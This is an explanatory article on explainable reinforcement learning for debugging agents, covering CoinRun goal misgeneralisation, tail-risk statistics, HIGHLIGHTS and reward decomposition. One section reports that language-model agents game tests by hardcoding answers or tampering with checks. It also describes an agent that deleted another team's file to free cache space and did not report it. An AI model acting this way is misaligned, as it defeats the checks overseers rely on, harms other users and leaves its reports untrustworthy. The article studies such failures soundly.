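# Using explanations to debug and repair reinforcement learning agents

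## What return measures and what it hides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have used it to build agents that play Go and StarCraft II, control robots and manage communication networks. Most current agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and the numbers in that network don't directly show why the agent acts as it does. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain this behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. Some of this work serves users who want to know whether to trust an agent, or regulators who want someone to be accountable for it. Developers have the narrower aim of finding out why their agent is failing, or might fail, and fixing it, and they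 usually have to start from a score.

### Agents, rewards and Q-values

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a game on a six-by-six grid, where a large treasure is worth 10, a small treasure 1 and a pit −5. Suppose that the game ends when the agent reaches any of these. The state is what the agent observes, here its own square and the positions of the treasures and pits. The actions are steps up, down, left and right. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action, such as 0 for an ordinary step or 10 for the step onto the large treasure. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish.

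Return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount on later ones:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, an agent six steps from the large treasure earns a return of 0.99⁵ × 10, or 9.51, by walking straight to it. Walking to a small treasure two steps away would earn 0.99. With γ at 0.3, the large treasure is worth 0.02 and the small one 0.30, so an agent trained with that setting will learn to go to the small one.

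The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q-value of the next action. Suppose the policy heads for the large treasure and γ is 0.99. A first step toward the treasure has a Q-value of 9.51. A first step in the opposite direction wastes two moves, so its Q-value is 9.32. A first step into a neighbouring pit has a Q-value of −5. A state like this, where the choice of action strongly affects the return, is called a critical state.

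Some evaluations replace return with accuracy, the share of test states in which the agent chooses the action that an expert or an exact solver has marked as correct. Accuracy counts the wasted step and the pit as one error each, though the wasted step lowers return by 0.19 and the pit lowers it by 14.51. Errors also accumulate over an episode. An agent that errs independently in 1% of its choices gets through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. An agent with 99% accuracy may therefore be nearly perfect, or it may fall into a pit in most episodes.

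### Averages and rare failures

Developers normally report the mean return over many episodes. An agent that earns 90 in every episode has the same mean as one that earns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the other. This difference may not matter much in a video game, but it matters a great deal if the agent steers a delivery robot and a return of 0 means a collision.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how large this effect gets in practice. They studied agents that must reach goals while keeping a running "cost" (one point for each safety violation at each step) within a budget of 25 per episode. Standard training methods apply the budget only to the average cost, so an agent with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10 passes with an average of 10. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation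 tasks and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. The average cost of the worst ten episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on the ordinary mean, so the mean was enough to show that they were unsafe. The clearest exception was constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm whose policies had a mean cost of 19, within budget, but averaged 139 in their worst tenth of episodes.

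A failure can also be so rare that no test episode contains it. If an agent fails once in 10,000 episodes, the chance that 1,000 tests all succeed is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A tester needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. An operator who runs the agent a million times should expect a hundred failures. Inspecting individual episodes can reveal failures that an average hides, but not failures that never occurred during testing.

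### Shortcuts: the CoinRun experiment

More tests of the same kind do not help when the agent has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic demonstration, using a small network that took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. The agent played CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to get a single coin. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels.

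Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Getting the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to the end wall. After the agent became good at the game, they moved the coin to random places. The agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping competently over obstacles. Going right and getting the coin had produced the same return throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

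Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what was rewarded. To distinguish it from a mere loss of abilities, they compared two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent pursues some goal, and the second is that it follows a mechanical rule from observations to actions. They averaged over possible goals for the first and possible rules for the second. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward is low but the goal-directed explanation gives the observed path the higher probability. On a small grid, the calculation worked as intended. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a simulated agent was goal-directed when it walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random when it started somewhere unfamiliar. Langosco and colleagues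 acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun rests on experiments.

The score alone would have been misleading in those experiments. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) retrained the standard agent and found that it still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the way to the right often leads through it. Without that baseline, the retrained agent would seem to be pursuing the coin a bit clumsily. The small difference between the two may come from better dodging of hazards. Langosco and colleagues had made a similar comparison using an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than the baseline implied, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

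They also examined the two parts of the training method, the actor (the policy) and the critic (which estimates the return still to come). They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates rose sharply near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned about the coin. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the screen that most influenced the critic, highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but the team judged the maps inconclusive on their own.

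Varied training levels had not prevented the fault because the coin's position did not vary. When the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had learned to seek a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it took the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. It trained in levels where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. This case is more worrying for a developer because no exact coincidence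 in the training levels produced it. The agent needed keys to open chests, but collecting them earned no reward in itself.

### When the reward is wrong

In CoinRun the agent was correctly rewarded for getting the coin. Its return fell once the coin moved, so a suitable test could expose the fault. A wrong reward is harder to catch because the agent keeps scoring well without doing the intended task. Rachum and colleagues plan to plant faults of this kind in a benchmark for explanation methods. In one of them, a traffic-light controller switches its signals back and forth, which raises the number of vehicles per second but lengthens the queues. That controller would earn a high return on any road network used to test it.

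Developers now train language-model agents partly by reinforcement learning, and these agents have the same problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), current agents write the expected answers to automated tests directly into their code, or tamper with the tests.

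How often agents cheat varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the high end, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the spread within Google's models is nearly as wide as the spread across the industry. Faisal also describes an agent that was given the job of freeing space in a build cache shared by several teams. It succeeded as measured by space freed, but it did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting the deletion.

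These rates are averages, so they can hide where an agent cheats. An agent that cheats every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23 scores 8.0%, and so does one that cheats in 8% of its runs in every scenario. A developer would treat those two agents quite differently. The UK AI Security Institute has a language model read each run for signs of cheating, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Cheating can also greatly inflate ordinary scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited runs on a set of security tasks and found that the pass rate considerably overstated how many tasks the models had solved honestly.

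### Whether better statistics suffice

Reporting better statistics than the mean is not enough to solve the problem. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) make the best-known case for better statistics in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They ran five published algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to see how far a published result could depend on luck. Papers on the benchmark had mostly reported three or five runs, but the median score needed about 50 to 100 before its uncertainty became small.

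Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values, and performance profiles, which plot the fraction of runs that exceed each score. They prefer to summarize results with the interquartile mean, the average after discarding the lowest and highest quarter of runs. They also suggest the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a target score.

These statistics address whether a ranking of algorithms would survive a fresh set of training runs. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, each run's score was already an average over 100 episodes, which hid a policy's occasional disasters before the statistics were applied. Applying the interquartile mean to a single policy's episodes would also hide such failures. The agent that earns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 otherwise would score 100, ahead of the steady agent's 90, because all its zeros fall in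 the lowest quarter of scores, which is discarded. The study does not propose this use, and a performance profile drawn over episodes would show the zeros.

Other measures suit a single policy better, and reporting one alongside the average can reveal the poor results that averaging hides. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) measures consistency across training runs separately from risk across repeated episodes of one trained policy. For risk it uses conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst fraction of cases. Tetteh and Fleming computed the same measure for their worst ten episodes. At a fraction of one tenth, the steady agent scores 90 and the erratic one 0. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) adds the single worst result and the share of runs that clear a threshold. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)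 already recommends worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks.

Testing can only partly overcome the rarity of failures. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, which is valid but thirty times the true rate in the example above. Ordinary runs also seldom reach the states that produce the worst outcomes. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives a method for choosing which state–action pairs to query so that each observation is as informative as possible about those outcomes. Another approach extrapolates from a few tests to the worst case in deployment, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts can be too low, even after safety training that reduces every risk score.

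More detailed statistics on return mostly don't help detect shortcuts or wrong rewards. The CoinRun agent would have excellent quantiles, worst cases and confidence intervals even over ten million levels if the coin were always at the right. A tester has to think of moving the coin, and then the mean return is enough to show the drop. If the reward is wrong, every statistic computed from it measures the wrong quantity, so the tester needs a separate measure of the task, such as the length of the queues.

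Measuring a fault well does not show how to fix it. After Tetteh and Fleming found the bad tails, they tried four families of stricter constraints on the navigation tasks. On the task they examined most closely, none of 17 settings brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget, and return fell toward zero as the penalties grew. But on simulated running robots, several methods controlled the tail without much loss of return. They suggest that the hazards in navigation may lie where the agent has to go, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

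### Three uses of knowing where an agent fails

Knowing an agent's strengths and weaknesses can help a developer find a fault, predict failures and repair the policy. In CoinRun, finding the fault means learning that the agent heads for the end of the level. Predicting failures means knowing that it will lose the levels where the coin lies off the agent's usual path. Repairing the policy means scattering the coin in some of the training levels. Each of these can be done without the others. With enough trial levels, a tester could predict the losses without knowing what the agent was pursuing, and a developer who randomised coin positions on general principle would remove a fault that nobody had noticed. Many researchers nonetheless expect explanations to serve all three purposes. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), for instance, presents methods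 that identify critical states as tools for both diagnosing failures and improving agents.

Researchers disagree about how to learn what return doesn't show about an agent, and how much of it anyone needs to know. Some would show people an agent's strengths and weaknesses and let them judge it. Others would trace each failure back to the reward, the inputs or the training code. Advocates of policies that people can read and edit cite agents that learned to play the Atari games Pong and Kangaroo by shortcuts. A more automated approach uses a program to pick out critical states and resume training from them, without anyone having to read an explanation. Other researchers hold that testing is enough without explanations when it is helped by models that learn which situations tend to end in failure. The disagreement is partly about the evidence that explanations are true of the agent, that they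 help people fix it, and that the repairs last.

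## The case for showing people where an agent is strong and weak

If a self-driving car copes well with motorways and badly with roadworks, a driver who knows this can take the wheel before the roadworks, and a developer can add roadworks to the training. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for explanations on both grounds, since people who correctly understand an agent's capabilities and limitations can give it the right tasks and see what needs adjusting before it is deployed. On this view, an average score is too coarse to act on, because people need to know how competent the agent is in different situations.

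The obvious way to learn where an agent is strong and weak is to watch it. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) point out that most of what an agent does is dull, and that viewers may give up before anything informative happens. They compare their approach to the videos that sports scouts compile from a player's games, but they also want to include the failures.

### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir's algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, has to decide which moments are worth showing. It defines the importance of a state as the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values there:

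importance = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose a delivery robot can turn left or right at a junction, with Q-values of 10 and 9.5. The importance is the difference, 0.5, so it hardly matters which way the robot turns. At the top of a staircase, stopping has a Q-value of 10 and rolling on has a Q-value of −40. The importance is 50, so the staircase is a much better candidate for the video.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the trained agent through simulated episodes (50 in Amir and Amir's experiments) and computes the importance of each state as it comes up. It keeps a fixed number of clips, five in these experiments. When a new state is more important than the least important one in the collection, its clip replaces that state's clip. Each clip covers 40 consecutive states, including ten after the important one, so the viewer sees how the agent got into the situation and what it did next. The algorithm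 then ignores the next 50 states to keep clips from overlapping.

A viewer would learn little from five clips of nearly identical staircases. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state in the collection. Suppose the collection contains a staircase with importance 50 and, as its least important clip, a narrow doorway with importance 20. The basic algorithm would replace the doorway with a second staircase of importance 45. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would keep the doorway, because it compares the second staircase with the first, which is more important.

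Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Their odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best one took more risks early on.

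A second experiment with 48 people compared the two versions of the algorithm. The diverse version raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold for the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart, but made no significant difference for the other pairs. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in both experiments.

These results are good evidence that well-chosen clips show people how skilled an agent is. But ranking the three agents by average score would also have given the correct order, and nobody in the study had to find or fix a fault. Rachum and colleagues list HIGHLIGHTS among the methods they want to test on that harder task, though their benchmark is still only a design. HIGHLIGHTS has become a standard starting point for other work. Saulières describes versions that add saliency maps or break the reward into its components, and *From Actions to Words*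 (2025), a paper on written summaries of policies, uses it as a baseline.

### Interestingness and competence profiles

A large gap between Q-values is only one reason to look at a moment, and Sequeira and Gervasio wanted a wider set of criteria. In a study with the game Frogger, they found that showing only good or only bad moments gave viewers false expectations. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) defines seven "dimensions of interestingness", which are properties of a situation that might make a person want to investigate further. Software computes each one at every time step, mostly from the networks the agent learned in training, and puts it on a scale designed to run from −1 to 1.

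| Dimension | What it measures | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Value | How good the agent's prospects are | The agent's estimate of the return still to come, rescaled so that the lowest estimate in all recorded episodes is −1 and the highest is 1 |
| Confidence | How decided the policy is | 1 − 2J, where J is the entropy (spread) of the action probabilities divided by its maximum |
| Goal conduciveness | Whether prospects are improving | The slope of the estimated return over the last few steps, multiplied by 100 and compressed to fit the scale |
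| Incongruity | How far events depart from the agent's estimate | Reward + γ × the new estimate − the previous estimate, divided by the range of rewards |
| Riskiness | How much a wrong action would cost | The highest Q-value minus the lowest or, for agents without Q-values, 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two likeliest actions |
| Stochasticity | How much the outcome depends on chance | The spread of the returns that the agent predicts for each action, averaged over actions |
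| Familiarity | How well the agent knows this part of its environment | 1 minus twice the average disagreement between several networks that predict the next state |

For example, an agent that gives each of four actions a probability of 25% has a confidence of −1. If it splits its choice evenly between two of them, its confidence is 0, and if it always picks the same one, its confidence is 1. Averaging each dimension over many episodes gives a profile of the agent's competence.

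Some of these formulas only loosely measure what their names suggest. The riskiness formula for agents without Q-values doesn't estimate harm, so a policy that chooses an action with 99% probability gets a riskiness of at least 0.96 whether the alternatives are fatal or harmless. The stochasticity formula gives the same score, −1, to a certain outcome and to an even gamble between the best and worst possible returns.

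People also have to interpret the dimensions. Sequeira and Gervasio applied all seven to a simulated one-legged robot and found that its confidence was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect. Low confidence can therefore mean either that the agent is weak in a situation or that its choice there doesn't matter, and someone has to watch the replay to tell which.

The most detailed diagnosis comes from Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent commanded a small army in StarCraft II and had to destroy a command centre at the far end of the map. On the way it could capture a factory, which usually brought siege tanks as reinforcements, or a starport, which brought aircraft called Banshees. The Banshees were especially useful because the command centre's defenders couldn't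 shoot them down. In 1,000 recorded episodes, the agent destroyed the command centre 36% of the time, lost its whole force 25% of the time and ran out of time in the rest.

This agent lacked the networks needed to measure stochasticity and familiarity, so the team used the other five dimensions. They clustered the episodes by interestingness alone, without using data on which units the agent had or whether it won. A program stretched or compressed the sequences in time to align them, measured how much they still differed, and grouped similar ones together. The team chose seven clusters and then looked at what happened in each.

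In two clusters the agent captured the starport and got Banshees, which it typically used to destroy the command centre. Its mean confidence in those clusters was 0.36 and 0.72. In three others it got siege tanks and then mostly wandered around. Its mean confidence there was between −0.37 and −0.25, and mean value was between −0.71 and −0.65. The agent had apparently not learned what to do with tanks, which gives a developer something specific to train. A developer could also have found this weakness by sorting the episodes by type of reinforcement and comparing win rates, but the clustering revealed it without anyone having to think of that sorting first.

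The team also looked for moments when a dimension was far outside its usual range. In one episode, the agent's normally high confidence in commanding the Banshees suddenly dropped around step 85. To find out why, the team trained a separate model to predict confidence from 529 features of the battle, then computed SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. From these values and the replay, they inferred that the Banshees had turned away from the command centre to help ground troops attacking enemy infantry.

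Sequeira and colleagues suggest two repairs. An operator could tell ground troops not to engage the enemy when Banshees are available, or a developer could change the reward so that the troops learn to stay out of the way. They tried neither, and they did not test whether other people could reach the same diagnosis. Their analysis plausibly explains two weaknesses, but nobody has shown that acting on these explanations improves the agent.

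### Counterfactual trajectories

All these clips and profiles come from episodes the agent played on its own. If it always starts in the same room and takes the same route to its goal, no clip or profile will show what it would do in the room next door.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) uses a second policy to show viewers how an agent behaves in unfamiliar states. The agent acts normally until a randomly chosen moment. An exploration policy then takes control for a fixed number of steps and steers towards states that the agent rarely or never visits. After that, the agent's own policy resumes, and each clip shows what it does from there.

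The exploration policy makes only legal moves, so every state it finds is reachable. Putting the agent directly into a random state would be simpler, but many such states could never occur. The policy is designed to cover states evenly because developers usually don't know which states the agent will encounter after deployment. A developer with a better guess can direct it to more likely states.

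Frost and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four connected rooms, with an agent that usually succeeded when it started in the room it had trained in and failed when it started in another. People watched ten clips, then saw the agent start in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three continuations showed what it actually did. Those who had seen counterfactual clips were right 36% of the time, compared with 15% for clips of critical states and 4% for random clips. Guessing would have given 33%, so the counterfactual clips did little more than keep people from being misled. The other two kinds of clip misled people badly, probably because people saw the agent succeed and assumed that it would succeed everywhere.

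Each group had only ten people. In a second task, people predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail from various starting points, and the three kinds of clip gave similar accuracy, between 63% and 69%. The researchers had also programmed the exploration policy by hand, which would be much harder in a large environment.

The method can't show situations that the training environment doesn't contain. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end wall during training, so exploring that environment would not show how the agent behaves when the coin is elsewhere.

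### From explanation to repair in Super Mario

Knowing where an agent is weak helps a developer who can retrain it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, wanted people without that expertise to repair the agent themselves. Their agent learned to play a clone of Super Mario Bros. on the game's first level, and the researchers then designed a new level where it failed in three places. In one, it ran into enemies when there were coins overhead.

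The user pauses the game, goes back to the frame where the problem starts and asks why the agent acted as it did, or why it didn't do something else. The system fills in a template to answer. For the bug with the coins, the answer was roughly that the space ahead was clear and the enemy was far away, so running right was certainly safe and would make progress. When the user asked why the agent didn't jump, the system's answer was that jumping would make no progress, but that the agent would have jumped if a pipe had been in front of it.

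Each part of the answer comes from the agent's own models or from a short simulation:

- The features mentioned, such as the distance to the enemy, are the ones that occur most often in states with a similar value where the policy chooses the same action.
- Words such as "certain" and "probable" stand for ranges of probability in the agent's learned model of the game.
- The goal is whichever component of the reward adds up to the most in a two-second simulation.
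- The comparison comes from simulating the alternative action for two seconds.

The user corrects the agent by editing the same template. In the coin example, the user specified the enemy's position, chose "jump right" as the action and set "kill an enemy" as the goal. The system then built a small practice area that matched this description and rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal. The agent began with the suggested action, then mostly followed its old policy. It took random actions 20% of the time at first, and five percentage points more often after each failure. Practice normally ended after three successes.

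The system used this experience to compute a patch with a new policy and new value estimates for the situation. To merge the patch, it replaced the old policy's actions in every state that matched the chosen features, and it added a tenth of the patch's value estimates to the old ones. Computing a patch took about 5 to 30 seconds on a laptop, so the user could watch the result almost immediately and try again.

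Thirteen people who were not experts in reinforcement learning tried the system, eight of them with a background in computer science. Twelve got the agent through the level, and eight made every change they wanted. Fixing the three bugs took just under 25 minutes on average. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to fix the bugs the usual way, by adjusting the reward and retraining. They trained eight new agents, which took between three and seven hours. Six of these agents overcame every bug except the one with the coins, and the other two overcame none. The researchers suspect the coin bug came from an error in the agent's model of the game, which a better reward would not correct.

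The study shows that non-experts can repair an agent quickly, but not how much the explanations contributed, because no group corrected the agent without them. When asked which parts of the template were most useful, 57% of users named the action and the goal, which are also the fields where they entered their corrections. Only one person named the comparison that answers a "why did" question.

The method also depends on an expert to describe the game in a small set of readable features. Some users couldn't make a change because those features couldn't express it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that contradictory patches for similar states can create new unwanted behaviour.

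### Faults that the agent's estimates miss

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's Q-values, which may be wrong exactly where the agent fails. Suppose the delivery robot never met a staircase in training. The true Q-values at the top are still 10 for stopping and −40 for rolling on, but the robot estimates 10 for stopping and 10.5 for rolling on, so it will roll on and fall. HIGHLIGHTS computes an importance of 0.5 from these estimates instead of 50, so it will probably leave the staircase out.

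Amir and Amir raise this objection themselves, writing that weak agents may not recognise states that people would consider important. There are signs of this problem in their results, where viewers significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to other clips only for the best-trained agent. One explanation they offer is that the other agents' Q-values were less accurate. If that is right, the method is least useful for weak agents, which are the ones people most need to repair.

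One proposal is to combine the importance estimates of several agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead selects states where two agents would act differently, because separate summaries can look alike even when the agents differ greatly in ability. To expose a fault, both methods need a second agent that doesn't share it. For example, two agents trained on the same CoinRun levels might both run past the coin, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

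Measured scores avoid this dependence on the agents' estimates. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct an agent and then judge whether the updated version was better. People who saw both versions in the situation where the versions' scores differed most judged 72.7% of harmful updates correctly, compared with 42.0% for people who saw them in the situation where they had given the correction. This method works for comparing two versions when the reward is right, but it doesn't find faults that both versions have.

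Sequeira and Gervasio's incongruity measure partly addresses this problem because it compares the agent's estimate with what actually happens. If the fall gives the robot a reward of −40 and ends the episode, incongruity before scaling is −40 − 10.5 = −50.5, which makes the moment stand out. But this works only if the fall occurs in a recorded episode and the reward function penalizes it. The traffic-light controller that switches its signals back and forth earns the high reward it has learned to predict, so its incongruity would stay near zero while the queues grow.

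Another reply is to let people choose what to look at. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a tool that lets users query an agent's behaviour instead of watching a fixed set of clips. A user could ask to see the robot near staircases, whatever its Q-values there, but would first have to suspect that staircases are a problem.

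## The case for tracing faults to the reward, inputs and training code

A clip of a robot rolling down a staircase shows a developer that something is wrong, but not where to fix it. The robot may have met too few staircases in training, its camera may miss the edge, or the penalty for falling may be too small. In other cases the agent is doing exactly what its reward encourages, like the traffic-light controller that switches its signals back and forth. Developers who start from cases like this one see many bad policies as correct responses to a faulty set-up. They want explanations to show what the agent expects to happen and which part of the reward drives its choices.

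MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue for tracing faults to their source because very different faults can produce the same poor score. The observations may be inadequate, the rewards badly balanced, the exploration too limited or the network too small. A developer who can't tell these faults apart has to change something, retrain and see whether the score improves.

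### Splitting the Q-value into components

Many reward functions are sums of separate components. Suppose a walking robot earns points for moving forward and loses points for falling:

reward = w₁ × progress + w₂ × falling

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each component counts. A developer can group the terms of the return by component without changing the total, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The Q-value therefore splits in the same way:

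Q(s, a) = w₁ × Q₁(s, a) + w₂ × Q₂(s, a)

Here Q₁ is the expected progress, and Q₂ the expected penalty for falling, after the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The components can be as complicated as the developer likes, as long as the reward is their sum.

Suppose the robot stands at the edge of a gap. Both weights are 1, the robot loses 100 points if it falls, and future rewards are not discounted.

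| Action | Progress | Falling | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 30 | −28 | 2 |
| Wait | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The totals make this choice look unimportant, and HIGHLIGHTS would give it an importance of only 1. The components show that jumping earns 27 more points of progress than waiting but raises the chance of a fall from 2% to 28%. A developer who finds that risk too high can see that w₂ is the weight to change. Raising it to 1.1 lowers the total for jumping to −0.8 and for waiting to 0.8, so the robot would wait.

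### Minimal sufficient explanations

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) splits an agent's reward into components to explain its choices. Researchers had already split rewards to speed up learning. The paper compares two actions by subtracting one action's component Q-values from the other's. In its example, jumping has an advantage of 27 for progress and a disadvantage of 26 for falling.

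With many components this becomes a long list, so they define a shorter version called the minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose a lunar lander prefers firing its main engine to doing nothing. Firing has advantages of 9 for velocity, 6 for position, 2 for avoiding a crash and 1 for leg contact. It has disadvantages of 10 for fuel and 1 for angle. The explanation takes three steps:

1. Add up the disadvantages, which come to 11.
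2. Collect the largest advantages until they exceed that total. Velocity and position are enough, at 15.
3. Remove the smaller of these, which leaves 9, and find the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the remainder. Fuel does so alone, at 10.

The lander fires its engine because velocity and position together outweigh everything against firing. Neither would be enough alone because of the fuel cost. A developer might notice that the crash penalty does not appear in this explanation.

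Juozapaitis and colleagues found something similar in their own Lunar Lander agent. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, its choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, and hardly at all on the rewards for landing and crashing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a related problem in language-model agents, where a reward combined points for correct answers with points for good working habits, such as avoiding redundant steps. The model could earn the points for habits without answering correctly, and good habits are often easier to learn than correctness.

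These explanations are only valid if all the component values refer to the same policy. An earlier algorithm, Hybrid Reward Architecture, learned each component's values as if the agent would go on to pursue that component alone. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its component values predicted that it would collect some gold as well as the treasure if it delayed ending the game, but its actual policy collected neither. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead chose the next action by its total Q-value and updated every component for that action. They proved that the component values then converge to the correct ones when they are stored in a table. A neural-network version also came close to the exact values in the grid world.

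The component values also exposed a fault in the training code. On Lunar Lander, the earlier algorithm learned huge positive values for components that could only be negative, such as the velocity penalty. The team traced this to Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights. Adam's early adjustments pushed some estimates slightly above zero, and the error grew because the algorithm uses its own estimates as training targets.

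### SAC-D and the influence metric

MacGlashan and colleagues extended the idea to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces. In their version, SAC-D, the critic has one output for each reward component and another for the bonus that SAC gives the policy for keeping its actions varied.

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. Suppose one critic estimates 10 for progress and −4 for falling, a total of 6, and the other estimates 7 and −2, a total of 5. Taking the lower estimate for each component gives 7 − 4 = 3, which is below both totals. SAC-D instead takes all its components from the critic with the lower total, which is 5 in this example.

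The team also wanted to know how much each component affects the agent's decisions. Their influence metric measures how far the policy's next improvement step would change if one component were removed:

influence of component i = λ × ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Q₋ᵢ is the Q-value without component i, ∇ gives which way and how steeply it rises as the action changes, and λ is the step size. Q minus Q₋ᵢ is the weighted component, so influence measures how steeply that component changes around the chosen action.

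A component can therefore be large but have little influence. Suppose that leaning slightly further forward raises the robot's progress value at a rate of 3 and lowers its falling value at a rate of 1. A third component adds 50 points at any angle, so it has no influence, while progress has 75% and falling has 25%. However, the metric considers only small changes, so it can miss a component that rules out a very different action.

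MacGlashan and colleagues plotted these shares over an episode of Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot crosses obstacles. Forward progress dominated except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it got stuck at a later obstacle, standing still to avoid falling. They suggest that more exploration might get it past that obstacle.

### Three diagnoses

The team used these tools to diagnose three problems. The first was in the inputs to a Lunar Lander agent. Near the end of an episode, the agent's predictions for the landing reward went flat while the actual return kept rising as the reward approached. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and the observations stay constant during that time, so they contained no information about how close the reward was. The team added an input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving.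 Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the typical prediction error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between predictions and actual returns rose from 0.52 to above 0.99.

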